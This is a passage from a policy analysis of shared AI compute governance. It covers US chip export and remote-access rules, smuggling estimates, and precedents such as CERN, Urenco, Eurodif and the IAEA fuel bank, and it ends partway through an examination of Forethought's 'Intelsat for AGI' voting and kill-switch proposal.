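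The department sent the draft to other agencies for comment in late February and soon withdrew it, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, which cites Reuters. An official told Reuters that the draft had never gone beyond an early stage. As of late 2026, therefore, no general US rule makes large exports conditional on investment or on an agreement between governments. Washington can still set such terms in individual licences, as it reportedly did by requiring matching investment from the Gulf states.

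A buyer that had to match every dollar with investment in an American data centre would need to raise twice the capital, which a Gulf fund can do more easily than most governments. Tom's Hardware argues that this requirement would double the price of the chips, but that overstates the cost, because the buyer would own part of the data centre and could earn a return on it.

The United States has also allowed sales to China of some chips it once withheld. Since January 2026, BIS has considered exports of Nvidia's H200, an older model than the GB300, case by case instead of normally refusing them, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). The rule's text in the Federal Register (2026) caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States. The buyer must also screen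 its remote users. Nvidia has since stopped selling the licensed H200s.

### The November 2026 rule on renting

In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. BIS did not say whether this covered a data centre in Malaysia that rented computing time to a Chinese company. Its earlier guidance on cloud services suggested that it did not, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose into the top ten importers of advanced American chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

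On 19 November 2026 BIS closed much of this route. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a foreign data centre will use the chips to give companies from China, or from 21 other arms-embargoed countries, more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. To calculate a chip's TPP, BIS multiplies its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation:

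- one H100: about 990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP
- chips needed to pass the limit: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760
- time for that many chips to train a model the size of Grok 4 at peak speed: 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (760 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 6.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or 21 years

The limit thus rules out very large training runs but still allows useful work. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on a version of the H100 with slower links. A customer with 760 chips could run that many chip-hours in five months.

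The limit appears to apply to all the restricted customers of a data centre together, so ten Chinese firms cannot each rent 700 chips there. BIS also counts sites that share workloads together. A company could still rent small amounts from unconnected providers, which would be enough for serving users but not for one big training run. Providers can exceed the limit without a licence only for systems that rank or suggest commercial products and content, such as a shop's recommendations. The exporter must report any such arrangement.

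An operator whose chips are already abroad needs a licence to begin renting them to a Chinese company above the limit, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already provide such access have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule also covers access used to train or supply models for restricted companies. A front company in Singapore therefore can't lawfully rent the chips, train a model and send it to Shanghai without a licence.

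Enforcement depends on chip sellers knowing who their customers' clients are. A seller must obtain the data centre's identity checks on its clients, including checks on who owns or controls each one. If the data centre refuses, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt first.

The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Recipients with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. As under the diffusion rule, an American company can bring chips into these countries more easily than a local one. Singapore is on the list even though it belongs to Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group.

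The November controls cover only chips outside the United States, so they do not stop a Chinese company from renting the same chips in Virginia. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify who was training AI models on their servers, but that proposal is now effectively dead.

BIS may also lack the authority to enforce all of this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to control rented computing. Congress has not passed the act. BIS now says that its 2023 restriction already applied when a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it invites companies that broke this rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote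 Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about past deals contestable.

Congress may settle the question soon. In early December its leaders agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The act has its own provisions on remote access by Chinese AI firms, and would bar sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. A companion bill would require exported chips to have some way to track their location or keep an inventory. Neither was law yet, although Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

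### How much gets through

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips, and the upper bound of Epoch AI's estimate for China is more than five times the lower bound. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a 2025 CNAS paper by Grunewald and Fist, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a median estimate of 140,000. Researchers have to piece such estimates together from court cases, resellers' offers and trade records, and successful smugglers leave little of this evidence.

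In the largest recent case, which remains unproven, the Singapore-based company Megaspeed reportedly made deals worth $12 billion for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). At an assumed $50,000 for each chip and its share of a server, that money would buy 240,000 chips. If a tenth had reached China, one customer would account for 24,000, as many as JUPITER has. But investigators have not published how many chips reached China, if any, and a company that buys chips in Singapore may also keep them there and rent them out.

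The evidence on renting is weaker still. Import figures show that Southeast Asia bought many more chips than its own AI industry seemed to need, but they don't distinguish chips rented by Chinese companies from those that served American cloud firms, local users or smugglers. The region's governments could help by collecting better records. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). It also reports that Washington may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

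Tracking software would make chips harder to resell. Nvidia will require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to install a program that lets American auditors see where its chips are. But this would not prevent remote use, since a company in Beijing can use a chip that stays in Kuala Lumpur.

### Neighbours in the same building

An operator can also refuse tenants. In a colocation centre, several companies rent space for their own servers and share the building's power and cooling. According to *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026), such centres make up more than 90% of the world's public data centres and hold about a fifth of global computing capacity. An American developer could be training a model one rack away from a Chinese company's servers, and the operator may never tell the developer.

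Shah and Feldman warn that a tenant or repair worker could hide a listening device near a rival's rack or swap a part for an altered one. They give no example of anyone stealing a model this way, so the size of the danger is uncertain. Attackers can also work remotely. But the owners of a new shared facility can easily take the precaution of writing a right to reject tenants, equipment and maintenance firms into the first contract. EuroHPC's rules allow foreign suppliers to be rejected.

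The US government has done less to restrict data centres than chips. The Commerce Department drafted restrictions on Chinese equipment in American data centres, but the Trump administration shelved them in early 2026 to avoid a quarrel with China. The United States cannot choose who uses data centres that others own abroad, but it can put pressure on their other customers.

### How a cable changed its builder

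It did that with SeaMeWe-6, a submarine cable running about 19,200 kilometres from Singapore to France. A consortium of more than a dozen companies, including Microsoft, Orange and three Chinese state carriers, planned to share the cost. Reuters reported in 2023 that the Chinese firm HMN Technologies had been close to winning the contract in 2020 with a bid of about $500 million, roughly a third below the first offer from its American rival SubCom.

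The US government then offered $3.8 million in training grants to five telecom companies along the route if the consortium chose SubCom. Its diplomats also warned members that possible sanctions on HMN could make it hard to sell capacity on the cable to American technology companies. The warning was probably more persuasive than the grants, since cable owners count on selling spare capacity. In December 2021 the Commerce Department put HMN on its export blacklist. Two months later SubCom won the contract after reducing its bid to about $600 million, which was still some $100 million more than HMN had asked.

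After the US government excluded a supplier, China Telecom and China Mobile withdrew from the consortium, taking about 20% of the planned investment with them. China Unicom stayed. In 2023 Reuters reported that the three Chinese carriers were planning their own $500 million cable between Asia and Europe, which HMN would build. If they complete it, countries on both routes will have more capacity, but US pressure will also have helped create a competitor.

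Partners in an AI facility would be even more exposed to such pressure. The cable's owners could find a builder outside the United States, but a group that wants the best AI chips has to buy them from American companies.

### How CERN ended its work with Russia

Removing a participant takes longer than rejecting a supplier, particularly when the participant helped build the machine. Russia had observer status at CERN, which let it attend meetings of the governing council, and a cooperation agreement under which its institutes worked on experiments. It was never a member.

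On 8 March 2022, twelve days after Russia invaded Ukraine, CERN's council suspended Russia's observer status and stopped new joint projects. In June 2022 it said it intended to end the cooperation agreement, but it let the current term run out. The agreement renewed itself every five years unless one side gave six months' notice. The council confirmed its decision in December 2023, and cooperation ended on 30 November 2024. A similar agreement with Belarus had ended in June 2024. By waiting, CERN avoided breaking a contract and gave the experiments time to reassign Russian work.

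The council also made exceptions, allowing Russian scientists employed by institutes in other countries to stay. CERN kept its separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, near Moscow, because that institute is an international organisation with several member states. Ukraine objected because the institute is in Russia and Russia is its main funder.

About 500 researchers with Russian affiliations lost their access to CERN. CERN had to find about 40 million Swiss francs that Russia was due to contribute to an upgrade of its main accelerator, and other institutes took over Russia's share of the experiments' budgets, about 4.5%. These sums are modest for CERN, but the loss of people who had built and maintained parts of the detectors is harder to measure.

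ITER kept Russia as a full member, and Russian factories continued to deliver components that nobody else was making. A member that supplies essential parts is much harder to remove than one that contributes only money.

Voting rules can also protect a member from removal. The charter of the AIIB, the Chinese-led development bank, lets two-thirds of the governors suspend a member that breaks its obligations, provided they hold three-quarters of the votes. The suspended member loses its membership after a year unless the governors lift the suspension. China holds enough votes to block its own suspension.

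A data centre's partners could cut off a member's computing time on the day they voted to expel it, because the operator only has to close the member's accounts. They would still have to agree on what to do with its money. Suppose a state paid €20 million towards a machine with a five-year life and was expelled after two years. If the machine loses value evenly, €12 million of the contribution is left. The other partners could refund this and divide the state's hours among themselves. If they kept the money, prospective members would have reason to fear losing theirs in a quarrel. The partners could also let the state keep its shares but not use them, as happened to Iran in the uranium enrichment company Eurodif.

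Even a well-written expulsion clause does not let the group take back a trained model that a member has already copied, or remove the host from its own building.

### Does exclusion create rival clubs?

Critics of exclusion argue that states which cannot join one group will build another. In *Global Compute and National Security*, Egan (2025) warns that relying too much on restrictions can alienate allies and encourage supply chains outside American control. China has a state chip fund of close to $100 billion, and even close allies of the United States have called for computing capacity from other suppliers. In its annual report, Nvidia attributes part of its competitors' growth to its own exclusion from China. Nvidia has an interest in saying so, but Chinese developers who cannot buy its chips do have to write software for other companies' chips.

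China now has its own international AI group. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Venezuela and Brazil, as well as ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026). The Asian founders include Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Laos and Indonesia.

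*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) compared the organisation's design with 14 other AI agreements and institutions. It found that no existing multilateral body combined membership open to any sovereign state, the absence of any test of political values and an agenda centred on development. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, but they acknowledge the organisation's weakness. In June it had no published budget or voting rules, and it scored one point out of five for formal structure.

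So far WAICO does not provide computing capacity. The day after the signing, President Xi Jinping offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). Reports of the launch mention no chips, computing time or access shares for members. But Huawei showed a large new AI computing system at the same conference, so hardware may follow if China can make more than it needs at home.

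American export controls alone also cannot explain WAICO. KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, who called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi put forward in 2023. Many of its founders could not afford a large AI cluster even without export controls. But four months after Brazil and Indonesia joined, BIS put both on its list of five countries that need licences. It gave diversion as the reason, and nothing suggests that it was punishing them for joining. The listing still gives their governments a new reason to welcome a Chinese offer if one comes.

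Supporters of exclusion can reply that a delay may be worth having even if some chips get through. Egan cites research which found that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability halves about every eight months. If exclusion cuts an outsider's compute by a factor of k, and its compute then stays constant, it reaches that level later by

delay = 8 months × log₂(k)

Suppose a country would have 100 units of compute without controls, but with them it has 20, plus 10 that are smuggled in. A third of its compute is then smuggled, as in Epoch AI's estimate for China. In this case k is 100/30, and the delay is about 14 months, compared with 19 months without smuggling. If the country's compute also doubled every year, the delay would be about 8 months with smuggling and 11 without. On these assumptions, smuggling on this scale removes only about a quarter of the delay.

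The value of those months depends on how the members use them. They might repair software before an outsider's model can attack it, or negotiate limits from a stronger position. If they only race one another, the delay gives them a commercial advantage without making anyone safer.

The delay may also be temporary. Suppose exclusion leads the outsider to build more chip factories, so that its compute doubles every nine months instead of every twelve. Starting from 30 units instead of 100, it would reach the level it would have had without controls after 36 × log₂(100/30) months, or a little over five years. From then on it would have more compute than if the others had kept selling to it, and they could no longer cut off its supply.

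## The record of shared uranium enrichment

States that feared losing access to nuclear fuel could buy a share in a foreign enrichment plant or build one at home. Their experience is the closest precedent for sharing AI compute, because enrichment plants are expensive and can serve civil or military ends, so partners wanted the output without spreading the technique. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises this to around 3.5% for most power reactors and about 93% for weapons. Reaching 3.5% takes six-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade, according to *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), a report by independent experts for the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares enrichment plants with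 data centres on similar grounds, since both need large investments and what they produce can be safe or harmful.

| | Urenco | Eurodif | IAEA fuel bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Treaty signed in 1970 | Founded in 1973 | Approved in 2010 |
| Sites | Plants in three countries | One plant in France | One store in Kazakhstan |
| What a participant gets | An equal stake and access to the technology | Uranium in proportion to its investment | The right to buy fuel in an emergency |
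| Who holds the technique | All three partners | France | Nobody needs it |

### Urenco's three vetoes

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands founded Urenco to develop gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the lighter uranium from the heavier. Their main motive was commercial. Each could have secured its supply by building its own plants, but not at a competitive price. They also had a political reason, because an enrichment plant on West German soil would have been controversial. The first German-owned capacity was therefore installed in a jointly owned plant at Almelo in the Netherlands, with an international team.

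The Treaty of Almelo, published in the UK government's *Agreement on Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge* (1971), gives each of the three governments, or its chosen company, the right to an equal stake. A Joint Committee of one representative from each government supervises the business and decides only by unanimous vote. It controls the security rules, the sites of major plants and any transfer of information, equipment or material outside the three countries. No member may exploit centrifuges commercially outside the partnership. The members also promised not to help any state without nuclear weapons, including two of the members, to acquire them.

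The treaty's clause on financing expansion would suit a shared data centre. The joint companies must try to meet every order from a member's territory, and must meet it if that member or its companies provide whatever extra finance the other partners refuse to provide. A member whose demand is growing can therefore pay for expansion without persuading the others to contribute, although the Joint Committee must still approve the site of a major plant.

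The partners planned to develop a single centrifuge, but each had already spent heavily on its own design, and in 1974 they agreed to continue separately. They also gave up equal ownership of every plant because they disagreed about when to build and how to sell. Each country instead held two-thirds of its own plants, and later 90%, before the partners eventually returned to single ownership. In 1969 the British government announced an initial capacity of 350 tonnes of separative work a year, the industry's measure of output, to be split between Almelo and Capenhurst in England, according to Hansard (1969), the record of the British Parliament. Urenco's capacity had grown to about 17 times that amount by 2005.

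A reorganisation in 1993 made the partners depend on each other more. Britain became the centre for plant design, the Netherlands for making centrifuges and Germany for research. Any member can leave the treaty with a year's notice and could keep its existing plant running, but that country would struggle to make centrifuges for new capacity. The IAEA's experts thought this division of expertise could make it extremely difficult for one country to take over a plant for its own purposes.

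Urenco later separated its centrifuge technology from the operation of its plants. The French company Areva needed centrifuges to replace its old plant, and in November 2003 it agreed to buy half of Enrichment Technology Company, Urenco's centrifuge business. The three Urenco governments and France signed a further treaty in 2005 to extend the Almelo safeguards to the joint venture (UK government). Because the joint venture develops and makes the centrifuges, a firm can operate them without learning how to build them. Urenco and Areva share the joint venture but run their own plants and compete for customers.

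### How Khan took the designs

In May 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, started work at FDO, a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner. He visited the Almelo plant within a week, according to a chronology by the Carnegie Endowment (2005). In 1974 he spent about two weeks there translating secret documents on German centrifuges into Dutch. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 and later led the programme that enriched uranium for its nuclear weapons.

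Khan admitted in 2004 that he had also sold enrichment technology to other countries (Breivik and Toft, 2007, *The A.Q. Khan network*). In the Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets*, diplomats said inspectors in Libya had seen two types of centrifuge equipment clearly based on designs from Urenco's Dutch unit and its German affiliate. Inspectors also found a large programme in Iran based on Urenco designs.

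A secret official Dutch report concluded that Khan had been able to gather everything FDO knew about centrifuges, according to a 2005 radio investigation reproduced by Kernenergie in Nederland (2005). Before the investigation, the usual account was that he had taken outdated designs from the Almelo plant. The government sent the Dutch parliament a report on the theft in February 1980, according to Hansard (1980), but the radio investigation said the government had withheld the information about the more modern technology.

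The other partners also learned late. In January 1980 a British member of parliament asked why the Dutch had waited four years to tell Britain about the breach. Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher replied that the Dutch inquiry had examined how far officials understood the significance of Khan's activities, but that she could not discuss its findings (Hansard, 1980). A minister had already told Parliament that the Joint Committee had agreed to tighter monitoring, with regular reports from each country's security authorities (Hansard, 1979). The leaks continued, and agents working for Iraq also stole Urenco technology, according to Hibbs and Rengifo (2013), writing for the Carnegie Endowment.

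Urenco's joint ownership restrained its owners. Germany and the Netherlands have never built nuclear weapons, though they had other reasons not to, including American protection. Joint ownership did not stop Khan, who worked for the supplier FDO, from taking designs. The Netherlands might have lost its own designs to him even without partners, since FDO would probably have worked for a national programme too. But the partnership brought German designs to a Dutch site where he could read them. The security of each partner's secrets therefore depended on how careful contractors were in all three countries.

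### A paid-up share that yielded no fuel

Eurodif reduced this danger by keeping the technology in one country. Its plant stood at Tricastin in southern France, and only the French knew how to make the porous barriers that separated the uranium. The other members put in money and received enriched uranium in proportion, much as EuroHPC's funders receive computing time.

Iran joined indirectly. It held 40% of a French-Iranian company, Sofidif, which held 25% of Eurodif:

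0.40 × 0.25 = 10%

This gave Iran a right to 10% of the plant's output. Iran also lent $1 billion to the French Atomic Energy Commission under agreements signed in February 1975, with a guarantee from the French state. In 1977 it paid another $180 million for future enrichment, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*.

Early in 1979, the year of its revolution, Iran stopped placing orders and suspended its payments. In June the new government announced that it was abandoning the nuclear programme and would buy no more enriched uranium. Eurodif and Sofidif started arbitration and asked a Paris court to freeze about 9 billion francs that the French side owed Iran under the loan. An appeal court released the money in 1982, but later rulings restored the freeze, and France's highest civil court upheld it in *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif* (1989).

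The judges in the Eurodif case held that a foreign state's assets are normally immune from seizure, but not when the state has committed them to the commercial activity in dispute. Estonia's data embassy treaty protects its servers in Luxembourg from seizure. A government that buys into a commercial data centre would need to negotiate similar protection. Its partners might refuse, because they would lose the kind of security that the frozen loan gave Iran's partners for their claims against Iran.

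France and Iran were close to a settlement in July 1991, but talks stalled when Iran made a last-minute request for enriched uranium, according to French newspapers cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt*. They settled at the end of the year without any delivery of fuel. Iran received a total of $1.6 billion in loan repayment and interest, part of it under an earlier agreement. American consumer prices had risen about 2.5-fold since 1975, so this was worth roughly two-thirds of the loan's original value.

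Iran kept its indirect shareholding, but the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) said that under the 1991 agreements it had no access to the technology and no right to take enriched uranium. By 2007 France was also withholding Iran's dividends under UN sanctions.

### Who broke the bargain

Iran later presented Eurodif as proof that foreign suppliers could not be trusted. Its ambassador wrote in a letter, reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication datée du 1er mars 2010 reçue du Représentant permanent* (2010), that a country which owned 10% of Eurodif and had lent it $1 billion had never received any enrichment service. He did not mention that Iran had cancelled its orders in 1979.

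The dispute therefore doesn't show how a host would treat a partner that kept paying. Iran did not want its uranium for about a decade, and when it changed its mind, France refused to deliver, saying the contract had expired in 1990. Iran had no working nuclear power station at the time, so France also had reason to ask what the fuel was for. Iran's suspicion also came from its dealings with other countries. In the same letter, Iran complained that the United States had blocked fuel for a research reactor in 1980 after Iran had paid more than $2 million, and that Germany had refused an export licence for fuel for the Bushehr power station despite a ruling in Iran's favour.

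The French refusal cannot have been the original cause of Iran's enrichment programme either. Iran received centrifuge drawings from Khan's network in 1987, four years before the settlement. But the refusal gave Iran's government an argument for continuing. Iran built its centrifuges from designs Khan had stolen from another shared enterprise.

Eurodif worked much better for its European members, which received their fuel but ended up with too much of it. Italy had taken a 23% share, then built fewer reactors than it expected and still had to accept and pay for its uranium. When Italy and Iran reduced their commitments, France's share grew and the plant became less multinational. A state that commits to 20% of a data centre's hours for ten years similarly risks paying for hours it doesn't need if its developers go elsewhere.

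Members also had to trust France's technical judgement. When Eurodif needed to replace its old process with centrifuges, the other shareholders could vote on the broad decision but could not see the detailed risk assessment. Partners in a compute facility would face a similar decision with every new generation of chips. They could avoid Eurodif's problem by requiring the operator to let their engineers test the hardware before a purchase.

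### What the experts recommended in 2005

Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, appointed the expert group in June 2004, a few months after Khan's confession. The group judged each arrangement by whether it prevented the spread of weapons and whether it assured supply, and observed that few had done both well. Urenco suited partners that had already developed the technology themselves, while Eurodif suited a group in which most members had not.

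The experts considered Urenco and Eurodif successes, yet concluded that past initiatives for multilateral nuclear cooperation had produced no tangible results. The two companies had begun as businesses rather than as efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Elsewhere, the economic incentives had seldom been strong enough, and governments had worried about supply and wanted plants at home out of national pride. The experts therefore thought a multinational plant needed a solid economic case, as a national one did.

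It saw advantages in joint plants. Staff from several countries can watch each other, which makes it harder for the host to expel them and use the plant for weapons. Inspectors also have fewer sites to cover. But foreign staff may take knowledge home, and some governments would see a shared plant as reducing their sovereignty and leaving the profits with a few countries.

The group did not recommend making participation compulsory. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises its members' right to peaceful nuclear technology, and states without nuclear weapons would probably give up national plants only if the nuclear powers accepted the same rule and moved towards disarmament. States would make a similar demand if Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement asked them to accept limits while the leading AI powers kept their own machines.

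One of the group's five suggestions was that the IAEA back guarantees of fuel supply, possibly through a fuel bank. A state that could count on fuel would have less reason to enrich uranium itself.

### The reserve in Kazakhstan

The IAEA's governing board approved such a bank in December 2010. It holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, the kind used in power reactors, at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in eastern Kazakhstan. The IAEA owns and controls the stock, which arrived in late 2019. The agency had to negotiate transit agreements with China and Russia, as well as terms with Kazakhstan and the plant's operator (IAEA).

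Donors pledged $150 million, which the IAEA estimated was enough to set up the bank and run it until 2036. The donors were the United States, the EU, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Norway, Kazakhstan and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. The investor Warren Buffett contributed $50 million through NTI, according to The Express Tribune.

A state can buy from the bank only if it meets three conditions (IAEA):

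- something has disrupted the fuel supply to one of its nuclear power plants
- it cannot obtain fuel from the market, another government or any other source
- it has a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA and is complying with it

The buyer must also pay the full cost of restocking. The IAEA's director general decides whether a request meets these conditions. This partly addresses the 2005 group's warning that a state seeking fuel might have to satisfy the 35 governments on the agency's board.

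No state appears to have drawn on the reserve, though an emergency stock can reassure buyers without being used. Andrew Bieniawski of NTI hoped it would give countries "the confidence to decide against building an expensive, indigenous enrichment capacity", but there is little evidence that it has changed any government's mind. The United Arab Emirates, one of the donors, renounced enrichment in a 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States, before the reserve existed.

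The bank's terms also limit its influence. The 2005 group had expected states that received supply guarantees to give up enrichment at least while the guarantee lasted, but states that use the bank keep their right to enrich uranium in their own plants (IAEA). That made the offer easier to accept. A government in a dispute over its nuclear activities has the most reason to fear losing its suppliers, but it may fail the bank's safeguards condition. Iran, for example, could hardly have relied on the bank during its long dispute with the agency.

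### Where compute differs from uranium

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of comparisons between AI and nuclear technology, describes proposals by AI researchers that combine features of the IAEA with those of bodies for aviation, climate science and particle physics. It also cites the objection that governments do not agree about the dangers of AI as they did about those of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. The physical differences between AI and nuclear technology also affect each lesson from enrichment differently.

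**Computing time cannot be stored the way uranium fuel can.** The uranium in Kazakhstan will still be usable in 2036. A reserve of compute would have to consist of idle chips, which lose value whether or not anyone needs them. At an assumed $50,000 per chip, 10,000 chips would cost $500 million. If they lasted five years, the reserve would lose $100 million in value a year, excluding the building and electricity, whereas the whole fuel bank cost $150 million.

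Cloud companies could offer a cheaper guarantee than keeping chips idle in reserve by promising to interrupt less urgent customers when a member lost its supply. That is harder to promise for AI than it was for uranium, because AI chips are scarce and any emergency allocation would leave another buyer short. In 2004 the world had the capacity for about 50 million separative work units of enrichment a year, the industry's usual measure, and needed only 38 million, so a state that lost one supplier could probably have found another.

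**Chips age much faster than enrichment plants.** Eurodif's original plant ran from 1979 to 2012. A share in an AI machine would become worthless decades before the machine reached that age. Iran waited 12 years for its settlement but received money, whereas chips recovered after 12 years would be of little use.

Most shared data centres resemble Eurodif more than Urenco in how little technical knowledge they pass to partners. A partner can run jobs on Nvidia's processors for years without learning how to manufacture one, just as Italy could use French uranium without knowing how to make the barriers. Joint ownership of the machines therefore poses little risk of spreading chip-making itself.

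**Trained models spread far more easily than centrifuge designs.** Khan's papers were only a start, and Pakistan needed years to obtain parts, build a plant and enrich enough uranium for a weapon. A thief who copies a model's weights has a finished product. The time needed to copy the 16 terabits of a trillion-parameter model over a fast connection is

16 terabits ÷ 10 gigabits per second = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes

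The thief would still need chips to run the model, but could rent them the same day and copy the model any number of times. The partners might take years to discover the theft, as the British did with Khan, and tightening security by then would not protect that model.

Large AI projects are harder to hide than uranium enrichment. The centrifuges needed to enrich enough uranium for one bomb would fit in a good-sized conference room, and the IAEA's experts estimated that an existing plant might produce that material within a few months. A leading training run needs tens of thousands of chips and a visible supply of power. A state that left a shared AI project would therefore find it difficult to train a leading model alone without being noticed.

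Inspectors inside an enrichment plant can take samples from its pipes or surfaces, and traces of uranium in those samples can reveal that someone has enriched it beyond the declared level. A chip keeps no such trace of past jobs, so inspectors at a data centre would need records made while the job was running.

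## Who controls what the machines do

The engineers who hold a data centre's administrator accounts can start a job, stop it or copy a model, whatever the partners have agreed about votes and shares. An agreement to limit the use of shared compute therefore has to bind those engineers or the machines themselves. Two recent proposals, neither of which any government has tried, attempt to set out in detail how to do this. One would let American allies build very advanced AI with the United States while preventing the United States from taking control of it. The other would let the United States and China check that neither was training such AI.

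### A joint project with one dominant member

The plan for allies is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The plan is modelled on Intelsat and uses the name "Intelsat for AGI". Its author describes it as closer to a work in progress than Forethought's usual papers and expects many of the details to be wrong.

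The project would have nine founders. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence with each other. The other four, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, supply essential parts of the chip industry. Forethought leaves Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, out of the founding group to improve the chance that China will join later. China, Taiwan, the EU and very large companies could buy in as ordinary members.

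The project would hire one or more companies, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, to develop the AI. It would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Members would promise not to train any other model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, about twice the amount used to train Grok 4, without the project's approval. Forethought hopes this would give the project a large enough lead to pause for a few months at dangerous moments without a rival overtaking it.

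| Holder | Equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries "in good standing" | 10% | Unclear |
| Countries, companies and individuals that buy in | 23%, sold in stages | Countries only |

Founders would invest in proportion to their equity. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, in which case the eight smaller founders, with 15% of the equity between them, would owe $150 billion. Extending the trend in the middle-power blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues from 2028 to 2030 gives a cost of about $38 billion for the leading run, and the eight would owe less than $6 billion. New Zealand could more plausibly afford to be a founder at the lower price.

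### What the votes would allow

A simple majority would settle most questions. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). These include which values the developers train into the model, when to deploy it and whether to release its weights.

The draft treaty in the appendix has a longer list of major decisions, including the choice of developer and amendments to the treaty. But it requires only two-thirds of the votes and omits the count of founders. The omission is serious because companies' shares carry no votes, so the American share of the votes rises further above 52% as companies buy more equity.

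| Who votes | Voting equity | US share of votes | Extra equity the US needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders only | 67% | 78% | None |
| Founders, and countries that have bought all 23% | 90% | 58% | 8 points |
| All holders of equity | 100% | 52% | 14.7 points |

If only the founders had votes, as might happen at the start, the United States could pass major decisions alone under the draft treaty. Non-founding countries would have to hold more than 11 points of voting equity to bring its share below two-thirds. The count of founders would prevent the United States from acting alone, because it would need the support of five of the other eight. Any four of them could block a decision, even though four average founders together own only 7.5% of the equity.

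The allies could never outvote the United States, however, so they could block a major decision but not force one. Neither list of major decisions includes starting or pausing a training run, so the United States could apparently do either alone if it followed a safety policy approved by two-thirds of the votes. It could also use a new model inside the project without anyone else's approval if "deployment" covers only release to the public.

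### Who can press the switch

Half of the project's computing capacity would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries. The leaders of all the founding countries would have access to "kill switches" meant to stop the United States from seizing the data centres once AGI exists. The main text of the proposal leaves open whether one leader could use a switch alone or several would have to agree, and the draft treaty does not mention the switches.

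Suppose each founder has a 2% chance in any year of shutting the project down wrongly, perhaps because of a false intelligence report or a quarrel over something else. If any one of the nine can do it alone, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.98⁹ ≈ 17% a year

or about 60% over five years. If six of the nine must agree, the yearly chance falls to roughly one in 200 million. That figure assumes the founders make their mistakes independently, which is optimistic for governments that share intelligence, since one false report could mislead several of them.

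A high threshold also makes the switch less useful in a real emergency. Suppose the United States seizes the data centres, and each of the other eight has a 70% chance of being willing and able to react in time.

| Founders needed to shut down | Wrongful shutdown in a given year | Allies manage to stop a real seizure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 99.99% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 99.9% |
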